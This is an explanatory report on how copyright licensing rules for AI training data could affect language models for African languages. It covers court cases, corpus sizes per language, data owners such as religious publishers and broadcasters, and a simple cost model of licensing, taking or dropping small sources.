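# Do licensing requirements for AI training data weaken models for underrepresented regions?

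## What is a licensing-based regime, and how does text reach an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes, translates and answers questions by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, called its pretraining corpus, most of which is under copyright. Since 2023, authors, newspapers and music publishers have asked courts to rule that AI companies need permission before training on copyrighted work. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have considered making this rule law.

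A permission rule would also affect people outside the lawsuits. A developer can easily find the *New York Times* and send it a contract. Finding whoever owns a 1980s novel in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and Niger, takes far more work for far less text, so a developer who needs permission may skip the novel. If most developers do the same, Hausa speakers get models that work less well in their language. How likely this is depends partly on the law and partly on how text gets into a model.

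### How developers assemble a pretraining corpus

Most of a corpus comes from web crawls. An automated program called a crawler copies a web page, follows its links, copies those pages too, and continues through billions of addresses. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes such copies for free, and the large companies also run their own crawlers. A website can post a file named robots.txt that lists what crawlers may not copy, but a crawler can ignore it.

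Most raw web crawl data is junk. Developers strip out menus and computer code, delete duplicate pages, run a program that guesses each page's language, and filter out whatever looks like spam. The language guesser and the filters were trained mostly on examples in large languages, so they are more likely to mislabel or discard a good page in a small language. Small languages therefore lose some text before copyright is considered.

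Developers value books because they are long and edited. They take old books from the public domain, buy and scan others, and have also downloaded pirated copies. A federal judge found that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Developers also license text. The Associated Press licensed part of its news archive to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2023, and News Corp followed with a deal reportedly worth over $250 million. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 such deals by April 2026. For languages that people speak much more than they write, developers use recordings and their transcripts the way they use books for English.

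Software then cuts all this text into short pieces and gives each piece a number. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece, and training adjusts its internal settings slightly to make the correct piece more probable. When training ends, the developer can delete the corpus and keep the model. The model doesn't store a library of documents, though it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared many times in the corpus.

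Copyright matters here because it gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, and developers make copies at every stage, when they download a page, save a cleaned version and load it onto the training machines. Nobody reads these copies, and much of what developers want the model to learn is facts, ideas, vocabulary and grammar, which copyright does not protect. Developers therefore argue that the copying is a kind of analysis and needs no permission. Publishers respond that the finished product competes with the works used to train it.

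### Four legal arrangements

A copyright exception allows a certain use of a work without permission. Article 3 of the European Union's 2019 Copyright Directive contains one for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It allows research organisations to mine works for scientific purposes, and the rights holder (the person or body that owns the copyright, often someone other than the author) cannot forbid it.

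An opt-out regime also allows the use by default, but the rights holder can object. Under Article 4 of the same directive, for example, anyone, including commercial developers, may mine a work unless its owner has reserved the right to do so.

In a licensing-based regime, also called opt-in, a developer may train on a protected work only with the rights holder's prior permission. The British government included this option in a recent consultation, describing it as strengthening copyright by "requiring licensing in all cases" (Kochetkov, 2025, *Who Owns the Knowledge?*). If the rights holder never answers or cannot be found, the developer may not use the work, whereas an opt-out regime would allow it.

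A statutory licence lets people use a work without the owner's permission as long as they pay. American music law has long had one. Once a song has been released on a record with its owner's consent, any musician may record a new version by paying a rate that a panel of judges sets, and the songwriter cannot refuse or bargain. Proposals in India and Brazil would introduce some form of payment for works used in AI training.

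A licensing-based regime requires prior permission to use text for AI training. A country that adopted a statutory licence for AI training would not have such a regime, because nobody would need permission. The 280 or so licensing deals do not amount to one either. Companies signed them while the law was unsettled, and Jurcys and Fenwick list their motives as reliable access to better data, less legal risk and a better public image.

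Copyright also requires prior permission by default. A country whose law has no exception that covers AI training therefore already has a licensing-based regime on paper, whether or not anyone enforces it. Parts of Africa are in this position. Cashdan, an economist and television producer in Johannesburg, points out that the largest AI companies mostly work under permissive exceptions, while researchers in poorer countries face copyright restrictions on data that was already scarce.

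### The United States and the European Union in December 2026

Congress has passed no rule on AI training, and American judges decide case by case under fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. They weigh the purpose of the copying (above all whether it is "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose), the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. A developer who wins in effect gets an exception to the ordinary requirement of permission, while one who loses must still meet it. Court rulings could therefore leave the United States with something close to a licensing-based regime without a vote in Congress.

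Developers have done fairly well so far in court cases over chatbots. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on copyrighted books was lawful but acquiring them from pirate sites was not. Anthropic settled, and ABC News reported that another judge approved a $1.5 billion payment in July 2026, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. The payment compensates for the piracy and does not set a price for training on books that a developer bought.

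Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, the owner of Facebook, in a suit by thirteen authors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but the record contained no evidence of it. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, reads Chhabria as believing that training is usually not fair use and attributes the result to poor lawyering. Better evidence of lost sales could change the outcome of a future case.

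On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, deciding against the developer in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The case concerned headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for the legal database Westlaw. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), ROSS's contractors drew on 2,243 headnotes to write training questions for a search tool that ROSS hoped would replace Westlaw. The court found that ROSS's use had the same purpose as Thomson Reuters's and was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million court opinions that anyone may copy, and the court held that "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

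The ruling does not settle the chatbot cases, because ROSS's system generated no text. The court stressed this point, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect other litigants to try its reasoning almost at once. The court's remark about necessity could even help small languages. Free text is plentiful in English but may not be in Tigrinya, so a developer who wants Tigrinya prose could argue that no substitute exists. None of these courts has faced that argument, and it may not get far, since the older cases on necessity concerned software that had to work together.

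The biggest legal test is the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in December 2023, in which publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works. The judge had not yet ruled on fair use in early November 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Music publishers argued a similar case against Anthropic on 21 October, also without an immediate ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026).

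Two amicus briefs in the *Times* case disagree about whether licensing can supply AI training data, the question that matters most for small languages. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Sag (2026) argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which sides with the publishers, maintains that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. Both could be right, because a market exists for large archives with one owner and a legal department, but it may never reach the millions of small sites and forgotten books that make up the rest of a corpus. Most text in small languages comes from those sites and books.

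A bipartisan US Senate bill would make AI companies liable unless they obtain explicit consent before training. In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, which Jurcys and Fenwick describe, the White House instead affirms that training is fair use and would leave the question to the courts.

As of early 2026, the European Union still had an opt-out regime. Since August 2025, its AI Act has also required companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. For models that were on the market before then, companies have until August 2027 to publish the summary. Kochetkov notes that these duties apply wherever the company trained the model, so they bind American developers who sell in Europe. Once an owner has objected to the use of a work, developers need permission to train on it, so the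 more owners object, the closer Europe comes to a licensing-based regime in practice. In January 2026, some members of the European Parliament called for a legal presumption against training without payment.

Policy can change quickly, as it did in Britain. The government preferred an opt-out, but of the more than 11,500 responses to its consultation, 88% supported mandatory licensing and 3% supported the government's plan. Kochetkov treats this as something like a public mandate, which seems too strong, since people with a stake in copyright are the most likely to respond. The responses still had an effect, and by March 2026 the BBC was reporting that the government had backtracked.

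As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a general requirement that developers get permission before training on text. In the United States, a single major ruling on market harm could bring such a requirement much closer.

### From a legal rule to a weaker model

A licensing requirement would affect a user in Kano or Addis Ababa through several steps. It would change which texts a developer can use, and therefore how much data is available in each language and each language's share of the corpus. A smaller share would lower the model's competence, meaning how well it understands and produces the language and how much it knows about the region's facts and customs. Lower competence would then affect users, such as when the model gives a wrong answer about a medicine.

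A permission rule can reduce the amount of text in a language without reducing its share of the corpus. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 billion words, 1 billion, or 0.1%, are in one small language. If a permission rule removes half of all the text, the language loses half its words but keeps its share. If developers instead license 90% of all other text but only half of the text in the small language, its share drops to about 0.056%. The second outcome is the concern under licensing, because the owners who are easiest to deal with mostly publish in large languages.

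Engineers call a language low-resource when little digital text or speech in it is available for training, regardless of how many people speak it. Hausa is low-resource even though it has tens of millions of speakers, while Danish, with about six million, has far more text online.

A licensing rule may not weaken models for such languages. The data may be scarce under any law, since a permission rule cannot take away text that nobody ever digitised. Developers may also take the text regardless. If the owner never learns of the copying, or cannot sue, the model loses nothing and the owner goes unpaid. Or the lost text may be replaceable. Gloria Emezue, a professor in Nigeria, promotes what she calls data farming, in which African researchers make new recordings in communities and ensure that some of the benefit returns there. If there is enough of that material and it is good enough, the web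 text matters less.

### What weak rights institutions are

Which of these happens depends heavily on the bodies that administer copyright. Where they are weak, a developer who wants to pay often cannot tell whom to pay. Authors and publishers may have left no written contract, a publisher may have closed, and an oral story may have no single author. Rights holders are even harder to identify for broadcasts, since one programme can involve a station, a scriptwriter and musicians. Cashdan mentions a group at the University of Pretoria that wanted to build a health chatbot from broadcast television shows and ran into copyright problems.

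Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages, met a similar obstacle with Bible translations. Its members had turned to them because, in many of the languages, few other texts of that length exist.

Registries would help, but copyright arises without registration, and many countries keep few records or none that a foreigner can search. The Anthropic settlement, which covered only books on file with the US Copyright Office, suggests how useful a register can be, since authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of those books by July 2026. Authors whose books were in the same pirate library but not registered with the office, such as a Yoruba novelist published in Ibadan, received nothing from the settlement.

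Collecting societies, which license many owners' works together and share out the fees, could replace a register. A weak society has few members, poor records of who wrote what, or no authority to license works for AI. A developer who pays one can't be sure that the money reaches the writer or that the licence covers the work.

Lawsuits are also slow and expensive. ROSS closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of a lawsuit that it lost on appeal five years later, and the *New York Times* has waited almost three years for a ruling on fair use. A small publisher in Kampala cannot sustain a case like that, especially against a company on another continent. The same weakness makes lawful permission hard to get, so careful developers have a reason to drop the text, while less careful ones have a reason to take it because a lawsuit is unlikely.

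## What data exists in African languages, and who owns it?

Most African languages have little digital text that a licensing requirement could remove from training data. A few organisations own a large part of this text, and several of them are in Europe or the United States.

### How much text there is

FineWeb2, a collection of web text in more than a thousand languages other than English, gives a good idea of what data exists. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*FineWeb2*, 2025) made it from 96 of Common Crawl's copies of the web, the latest from April 2024. An earlier collection, FineWeb, covers English.

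Engineers measure training text in tokens, the short pieces into which software cuts it. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens available in African languages in three web collections, FineWeb2, WURA and MADLAD-400, to give existing models extra training in 20 of those languages. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) counted English and Finnish tokens with the same software, so the numbers are comparable.

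| Language | Tokens in FineWeb2 (FineWeb for English) | Tokens in FineWeb2, WURA and MADLAD-400 combined |
|---|---|---|
| English | 17 trillion | – |
| Finnish | 48 billion | – |
| Swahili | 1.05 billion | 2.92 billion |
| Amharic | 404 million | 989 million |
| Zulu | 159 million | 350 million |
| Yoruba | 90 million | 258 million |
| Hausa | no figure | 500 million |
| Luo | 2 million | 2 million |

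The combined column probably counts some pages more than once, because the collections draw on overlapping parts of the web. Yu and colleagues give no FineWeb2 figure for Hausa, so the Hausa total includes only the other two collections and may be too low.

Finnish has about 5.5 million speakers and Yoruba roughly 45 million, yet the FineWeb2 dataset contains more than 500 times as much Finnish. That is almost 9,000 tokens per Finnish speaker and two per Yoruba speaker. English has some 16,000 times as much text as Swahili, or about 20,000 times as much when counted in words. Penedo and colleagues count 570 million words of Swahili and 240 million of Amharic, while *Language Data Visualization*, a chart from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, puts English at about 11.5 trillion.

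Welsh, which fewer than a million people speak, has 523 million words in FineWeb2, nearly as many as Swahili. The amount of text in a language evidently depends less on how many people speak it than on whether governments, schools and businesses publish in it. In *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research* (2025), Okorie, a legal scholar at the University of Pretoria, attributes the shortage of text in African languages partly to colonial history and partly to the languages that people use in business and public life.

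Newer crawls help only somewhat. HPLT 3.0, which a European academic consortium released in 2025, has about 13 trillion tokens outside English, about 2.7 times as many as FineWeb2. Finnish rises to 73 billion tokens. If Yoruba grew in proportion to the whole collection, it would reach about 240 million, roughly one three-hundredth of the Finnish total.

The numbers fall quickly below Yoruba. Several million people in Kenya and Tanzania speak Luo, but FineWeb2 has only two million tokens of it. It has about 541,000 tokens of Umbundu, a major language of Angola, and 33,366 of Chokwe, spoken in Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is less text than a short novel. Yu and colleagues left both languages out of their training. Burchell and colleagues' *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) lists 4.0 million words in 5,721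 documents for Bambara, the most widely spoken language of Mali.

Even these counts are too high, because software mislabels the language of some crawled pages. Where a small language has a larger relative, Penedo and colleagues found that pages in the larger language could make up more than 90% of those labelled as the small one. They removed many of these mislabelled pages using lists of distinctive words. Their test models for Swahili did best after the team discarded almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili, keeping those the software was more confident about. In HPLT 3.0, readers who checked a sample of the Yoruba pages judged 4% to 11% to be in the wrong language, and found stray menus, cut-off text and similar defects in another 7% to 16%.

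Developers who want more text than this have to repeat it or generate more. Yu and colleagues trained their models on the Yoruba text about four times over. *YoNER* (2026) describes a Yoruba model whose developers started with about 347 megabytes of text and added machine translations of English until they had more than 1.93 gigabytes, so more than four fifths of the corpus is machine-translated.

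### Bibles and Wikipedia

FineWeb2 contains 1,868 combinations of a language and a script. In 1,320 of them, or about 70%, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia websites. Penedo and colleagues report that the Bible accounts for most of this material.

The 70% figure gives every language the same weight, and about a third of the combinations have 100 documents or fewer, so it does not describe Swahili or Yoruba. HPLT 3.0 covers only about 200 combinations, which makes it a better guide to languages of moderate size. Oepen and colleagues found that Bible websites supplied more than half the documents in up to 25 of these combinations, and they identify African languages as the most affected.

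Most of the pattern exists because religious publishers translate into languages in which hardly anyone else publishes. Software that identifies a page's language adds to it, because the software needs clean examples to learn from, and for many small languages the only clean example is a Bible. It probably recognises a psalm more readily than a football report, so the web may contain somewhat more everyday writing in these languages than the crawls show.

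Yoruba data comes from more varied sources. Of the 347 megabytes of text used to train the model in *YoNER*, 153 came from a filtered web crawl. The largest news source was Britain's BBC, whose Yoruba service supplied 15 megabytes. The Nigerian newspaper *Alaroye* supplied 10, and two other news sites supplied smaller amounts. News contributed about three times as much as Wikipedia, which supplied 11 megabytes.

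A permission rule would treat Wikipedia and the Bible differently. Volunteers write Wikipedia under a licence that already lets anyone reuse the text if they credit it and share adapted versions on the same terms. Courts haven't settled what those conditions mean for a trained model, but a developer doesn't need to find or pay anyone.

A Bible translation has its own copyright, which usually belongs to the body that commissioned it. Some nineteenth-century missionary translations are now in the public domain, but modern revisions are not. The Bible websites that Penedo and colleagues found most often across small languages include those of two American organisations, Biblica and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and that of the Bible Society of South Africa.

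It is fairly clear who holds the rights to these texts and can license them. If licensing were required, developers might therefore have to do much less searching for the smallest languages than for novels or newspapers, since they could cover a great many languages by writing to a dozen religious publishers. But because so few publishers hold these rights, one refusal can remove text in hundreds of languages.

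### The JW300 corpus

In 2019 the researchers Agić and Vulić released JW300, a corpus they had copied from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. It covered 343 languages and matched sentences in one language with their translations in another, which is the kind of data translation software is trained on.

Masakhane, the network of African language researchers, had few alternatives to JW300. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) lists only six African languages with publicly available paired news texts: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The Hausa set had 5,898 sentences and came from Iran, under the name of its long-time supreme leader, Khamenei. The researcher added 2,767 newly translated sentences from other news sites to include more West African news. With JW300, by contrast, Masakhane's members built 45 models that translated from English into 32 African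 languages, according to Okorie.

*Licensing African Datasets to ensure support for Research and AI*, a February 2025 talk by Melissa Omino, explains how the project ended. Omino heads a centre for intellectual property law at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Masakhane's members thought about copyright only after they had collected the data, and asked the centre whether they could use it. The lawyers found that the website's copyright notice specifically excluded text and data mining, and that the owner was a company registered in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked how an American company could own text in languages from all over Africa, and Omino answered that this was how the law worked. Copyright covers the sentences that the Witnesses' translators wrote, not the languages themselves, but in some languages those sentences were much of what a researcher could find online.

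Omino says that Masakhane then abandoned the corpus. Okorie adds that the Jehovah's Witnesses had refused to license it. Okorie and Marivate (2024) write in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* that the copyright holder removed the corpus from the public domain. That wording is loose, because the text was never in the public domain, though anyone could download it before access ended. The accounts are consistent if the notice forbade mining and the organisation declined to make an exception.

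Agić and Vulić took much of the corpus from the Witnesses' magazines, *The Watchtower* and *Awake!*, which also carry articles on health, family life and other everyday subjects. Omino's description of the texts as Bible translations is therefore too narrow, as is Okorie and Marivate's description of them as biblical texts. Modern magazine prose is more useful than scripture for building a translation tool, but it is less likely to be free of copyright, since articles from recent decades are too new to have entered the public domain.

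The owner in this case was easy to find, its rights were reasonably certain, and it was able to answer, so none of the weaknesses that make African rights hard to clear played a part. It refused permission, and a better register or a stronger collecting society would not have changed that unless the law had also limited the owner's power to refuse.

The refusal did not keep the Witnesses' text out of AI training either. Penedo and colleagues list the Witnesses' website, jw.org, among the Bible domains they found most often in the small-language parts of FineWeb2, which anyone can download. The African researchers who asked for permission lost the corpus, while any developer can get pages from the same site through the crawl without asking. A European university might even be legally allowed to use the text under the EU's exception for research organisations, though it could not then publish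 the result as Agić and Vulić did.

Masakhane's members went on to collect new data, as did the Kenyan project Kencorpus. Collecting data from speakers is slow and, as Omino stresses, expensive.

### Broadcasters and newspapers

Public broadcasters may hold more material in African languages than anyone else. South African and Nigerian laws require them to carry programmes in their country's languages, so their archives contain decades of news in languages that have few books.

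Okorie describes how the Data Science for Social Impact group at the University of Pretoria asked the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC) for several years for permission to use the archive of text, audio and video on its news website. The group wanted to build software that sorts and translates news and identifies the names of people and places. At a conference in January 2023, a former SABC board member suggested why staff had hesitated. The broadcaster drew about 80% of its income from commercial sources and 3% from the state, and an official who gave the archive away might be giving up future revenue. The former board member imagined the official wondering, "Am I gonna get into trouble if I give a blank cheque?"

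The group sent a formal proposal that April. It says the SABC was willing to grant a free licence, but only for the research in the proposal, and the group could not pass the licence on to others. The SABC would also own any translations that the new tools produced and any datasets that the researchers labelled. The group had planned to release its data and models for other researchers to use, so these terms defeated much of the project's purpose. This is the researchers' account, and Okorie works at the same university. The parties remained far apart even though the licence was free, which suggests that licensing is not mainly a question of fees.

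The SABC's rights in its own news text are fairly clear. Okorie thinks it highly likely that this text qualifies for copyright, as does that of Nigeria's public broadcasters, the Nigerian Television Authority and the Federal Radio Corporation of Nigeria. Rights in drama and music are harder to settle because they have several owners. Okorie also argues that researchers at public institutions should not need a licence for material that public bodies hold. In South Africa and Nigeria, that argument rests on fair dealing, an older exception that allows some uses for purposes such as research. A developer with a commercial product would have a much weaker claim to that exception.

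Okorie and Marivate report that commercial news services also worry about giving away something valuable. They doubt that a licence limited to non-commercial use would address this worry, because an owner can hardly track a text once somebody has trained a model on it.

Among newspapers and news sites, the BBC is probably the simplest to license from. It employs people to sell rights and can decide for its whole Yoruba service. A paper such as *Alaroye* may not be able to license its back issues so easily, because that depends on what its contributors agreed to.

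Under South Africa's Copyright Act of 1978, a newspaper owns the copyright in its staff journalists' articles only for publication in newspapers and magazines, and the journalists own the remaining rights. Training a model is not publication of that kind, so unless its reporters had signed those rights over by contract, a newspaper that sold its archive to an AI company might be selling rights that belong to them.

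### Book publishers, universities and digitised archives

The same problem is worse for books. A publisher's right to license a novel for AI training depends on its contract with the author, and a contract from the 1980s is unlikely to mention training. If the author granted only the right to print, the developer needs permission from the author or the author's heirs. Few older books in African languages are online, so web crawlers miss most of them and someone must scan them first.

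Universities often hold copies of texts that they do not own. Kielipankki, the Language Bank of Finland, distributes the Helsinki Corpus of Swahili, about 25 million words of written text, under its own licence terms. The University of Helsinki can license the grammatical labels and English glosses that its researchers added, but whether it can license the text itself depends on what the original writers and publishers allowed. The sentences within each document are also shuffled in the distributed version. This matters little for studying grammar, but a model needs text in its original order to learn how one sentence leads to the next.

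Readex, an American company, sells libraries access to scans of African newspapers from 1800 to 1922. Most of these issues are old enough that anyone can use the words without permission, but Readex controls the scans and can forbid bulk copying in its contracts with libraries. A copyright exception for AI training would not remove that restriction unless it also overrode contracts. For newspapers from the 1960s onwards, a developer could need permission from both the company that holds the scans and whoever owns the articles.

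The people who compile web crawls are in no better position to grant rights. Oepen and colleagues acknowledge that much of the text in web archives is under copyright or has terms that were not meant to allow AI training, and that another large part has no terms at all. They release the HPLT 3.0 dataset without claiming or granting any rights in the text, and leave each user to work out what local law permits. They justify using the archives partly on the grounds that, for languages with small or moderate amounts of data, "there exist no alternative data sources on this scale".

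Existing collections of Swahili text are small compared with what is on the web. The Helsinki corpus has 25 million words, and *Kencorpus* (2022) reports another 1.8 million that Kenyan researchers gathered. Together that is less than 5% of the 570 million Swahili words in FineWeb2. Bambara has only 4.0 million words on the web, and an archive the size of Helsinki's would hold six times as much. For a language like that, a single broadcaster or newspaper with a large archive could matter more than everything a crawler can reach.

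## When does a developer license a small source, drop it or take it?

A developer that finds a useful source, such as the archive of a Yoruba newspaper, can pay for a licence, train on the text without asking, or leave it out. The decision depends mostly on what each option costs, as a simple model can show.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a source is worth V to the developer. A licence costs P, the owner's price, plus F, the fixed cost of finding the owner, checking that the owner holds the rights and negotiating a contract. Training without a licence costs q × C on average, where q is the chance that someone brings a claim and C is what the claim would cost in damages, legal fees and bad publicity. A developer that cares only about money picks the cheaper option if it costs less than V, and otherwise drops the source.

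F hardly depends on how much text a source holds, which puts small sources at a disadvantage. If F is $20,000, which might pay for a few weeks of work by a lawyer and a researcher, it comes to $0.01 a token for a source of 2 million tokens, about the size of all the Luo text in FineWeb2. For a source of 2 billion tokens, it comes to $0.00001 a token.

The table below uses more invented numbers. Each token is worth $0.0025 to the developer, and the owner asks $0.001 for it. The small source is then worth $5,000, but a licence costs $22,000. The large source is worth $5 million, and a licence costs $2.02 million. A claim costs $1 million for the small source and $50 million for the large one.

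| Chance of a claim | Small source (2 million tokens) | Large source (2 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Take it (expected penalty $1,000) | Take it (expected penalty $50,000) |
| 1% | Drop it (expected penalty $10,000) | Take it (expected penalty $500,000) |
| 10% | Drop it (expected penalty $100,000) | License it (expected penalty $5 million) |

The developer never licenses the small source, however likely a claim becomes, because the deal costs more than the text is worth. It takes the text if the chance of a claim is below 0.5% and drops it if the chance is higher. It takes the large source until the chance of a claim reaches about 4%, then licenses it. Tougher enforcement therefore leads the developer to pay the owner of the large archive and drop the small source from the corpus.

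Where rights institutions are weak, F is higher because owners are hard to find, and q is lower because few owners can sue. Both make taking the text more attractive. As long as a penalty depends on the owner going to court, developers will probably take most text from these places without paying.

Developers would drop a small source if the law made them prove permission for everything in the corpus, for example to a regulator with the power to inspect it. Using a novel from Kampala without permission would then carry the same risk as using one from New York, but clearing the rights to the Kampala novel would still cost more. The legal presumption that some members of the European Parliament want would have a weaker effect, because it would make claims easier to win but somebody would still have to bring them.

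The Anthropic settlement fits this pattern, since the company paid nothing for pirated books that nobody had registered with the US Copyright Office. C also varies between developers. It was probably high for Masakhane, which depends on goodwill and gave up the JW300 corpus.

The results depend heavily on the value of a token, which outsiders can only guess from a few prices. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists a 2024 deal in which HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft for $5,000 a title, half of it for the author. If a book has about 130,000 tokens, that is roughly $0.04 a token, and four books would cover the $20,000 fixed cost. Ordinary web text must be worth far less. If a developer paid $1 billion for the 17 trillion English tokens in FineWeb, each would cost about $0.00006. At that value, a source would need about 340 million tokens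 to cover the fixed cost, more than all the Yoruba text in FineWeb2, WURA and MADLAD-400 combined.

An extra token may improve a model more in a small language than in English. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite research in which performance improves with the size of the dataset raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.5, so each extra token helps less than the one before. Another 2 million tokens would double the Luo text in FineWeb2 but make no noticeable difference to the amount of English text. But a developer gains from a better Luo model only if enough Luo speakers pay for the product or it has some other reason to serve them.

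### Who has signed licensing deals

The model predicts that developers will license from owners of large archives who could credibly sue. Public lists of deals offer limited support for this.

The Copyright Alliance represents rights holders and publishes *AI Licensing for Creative Works* to show that licensing works, so this is the list most likely to make the market look broad. It even includes ongoing negotiations. Apart from two large bundles, it names about 50 publishers and databases that license text, most of them American or British and none African. One of the bundles includes *The Nation*, which appears to be the American magazine rather than one of the Nigerian or Kenyan newspapers that have used the same name.

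Lists from people with less at stake look much the same. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 data deals, though it marks four of them as disputes in litigation. Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, listed 41 deals by news publishers as of May 2026.

| List | Size | Main languages of the named text publishers, besides English | African licensors named |
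|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Alliance | About 50 text licensors, plus two bundles | Dutch, French, German, Italian, Norwegian, Spanish, Swedish | None |
| Jia and colleagues | 73 deals | French, German, Norwegian, Spanish, Swedish | None |
| Press Gazette | 41 deals | French, German, Norwegian, Spanish, Swedish | None |

Jia and colleagues warn that many deals are private and that the public ones skew towards large, English-language and American agreements, so an African publisher may have signed one without announcing it. But Olufemi, who founded the Nigerian data journalism organisation Dataphyte, also writes in *Who benefits from Africa’s stories?* that no African media house appears publicly in any licensing agreement with a major AI company. He wants African publishers to bargain together for payment.

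Factiva, a news database owned by Dow Jones, is the one probable exception. It has agreements covering nearly 4,000 sources in more than 160 countries and 29 languages, according to a press release quoted in Brown's *Platforms and Publishers*. Africa has 54 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so some of those sources must be African. But the agreements cover a tool that summarises Factiva's own search results, which is a much narrower use than training a general model. With only 29 languages across more than 160 countries, most of the African sources probably publish in English, French, Arabic or Portuguese.

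Larger rights holders are more likely to get licensing deals. A representative of a British licensing body told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to involve the larger developers and the larger publishers. A report for the British record industry counted 274 AI licensing deals across the creative industries by early 2026 but found that few independent music companies had taken part, according to Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries*. The vast majority of news publishers can afford neither a formal deal nor a lawsuit, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

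The cost of finding owners does not explain every absence from the lists. South Africa and Nigeria have English-language newspapers with large archives and owners who are easy to identify, and these papers are missing too. A low chance of a claim and low commercial value to the developer explain their absence better than F.

Lawsuits from other countries suggest that the chance of a claim affects a developer's choice. Press Gazette lists 23 suits against AI companies, none with an African claimant. In Brazil, the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the case ended with a licensing deal in May 2026, according to Everything-PR, a public relations trade site. In India, publishers complained in court that OpenAI had signed partnerships elsewhere but none with them. OpenAI argued that Indian judges had no jurisdiction because its servers were outside India. If African courts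 accepted that argument, African publishers would have to sue abroad, and the chance of a claim would be close to zero.

Suing does not guarantee a deal either. The Danish publishers' joint body says OpenAI declined to negotiate seriously and then refused to meet a government-appointed mediator. The body went to court in February 2026. Denmark has strong institutions, so this is discouraging for African publishers who hope that organising will be enough.

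South Africa has gone further than its neighbours, through competition law. Acts Online's *Competition Commission* (2025) summarises the final report of the competition regulator's inquiry, which found that AI chatbots had scraped news content to train language models without paying for it. Google agreed to a funding package of R688 million (about £30 million), and the regulator also announced enforceable remedies for Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments include industry training with support for vernacular languages, and the regulator can take companies to a tribunal for breaking them, as Tech Policy Press explains. The package funds journalism and does not set a price for anyone's archive, but the regulator imposed a cost on these companies that no single South African publisher could have.

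The totals also overstate how much training text developers buy. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) lists 48 deals with news publishers, far more than for music or images. But a growing share of deals pay for live access, which lets a chatbot look up current articles when it answers a question. The newsletter counts two such deals in 2023 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026. Live access to a Hausa news site would help a chatbot report today's news without teaching the model to write better Hausa.

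### What could make small deals worthwhile

Text in small languages may be cheap to get. Translators often charge something like $0.15 a word, so a developer could commission 4.0 million words of new Bambara text, as much as HPLT found on the web, for about $600,000. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than 400 times that amount. Large languages would be far more expensive to commission, since *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people to produce a model's whole training dataset would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

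However, the number of owners matters more than the number of words. If 500 people and organisations owned the Bambara text, clearing it at $20,000 each would cost $10 million, or $2.50 a word, even if every owner then gave the text away. That is more than it would cost to commission the same amount of new text. Text in many of the smallest languages probably has far fewer owners, and a single contract with a religious publisher would spread F over so many languages that it became negligible for each. The problem is therefore likely to be worst for languages in the middle, such as Yoruba and Amharic, which have a varied press and many small websites.

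Software could also lower F. Jurcys and Fenwick propose "agentic copyright", in which AI agents negotiate permission, credit and payment on behalf of creators and users. In the example above, cutting F from $20,000 to $500 would lower the cost of licensing the small source to $2,500, half of what the source is worth. The developer would then license it whenever the chance of a claim exceeded 0.25%. Jurcys and Fenwick expect new problems, since agents may misunderstand one another, clash or collude to fix prices, and they want human institutions to supervise the market.

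Jia and colleagues propose a market that would test a sample of each dataset on a small model, estimate how much the whole dataset would improve a large one, and group small owners into temporary unions to sell together. This could help a rare language, because buyers would judge its text by how much it improves the model rather than by how well known its owner is. The market has not been built, but simpler systems already exist. Really Simple Licensing, launched in 2025, lets publishers post their payment terms in one place, and the Reuters Institute reports that Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces.

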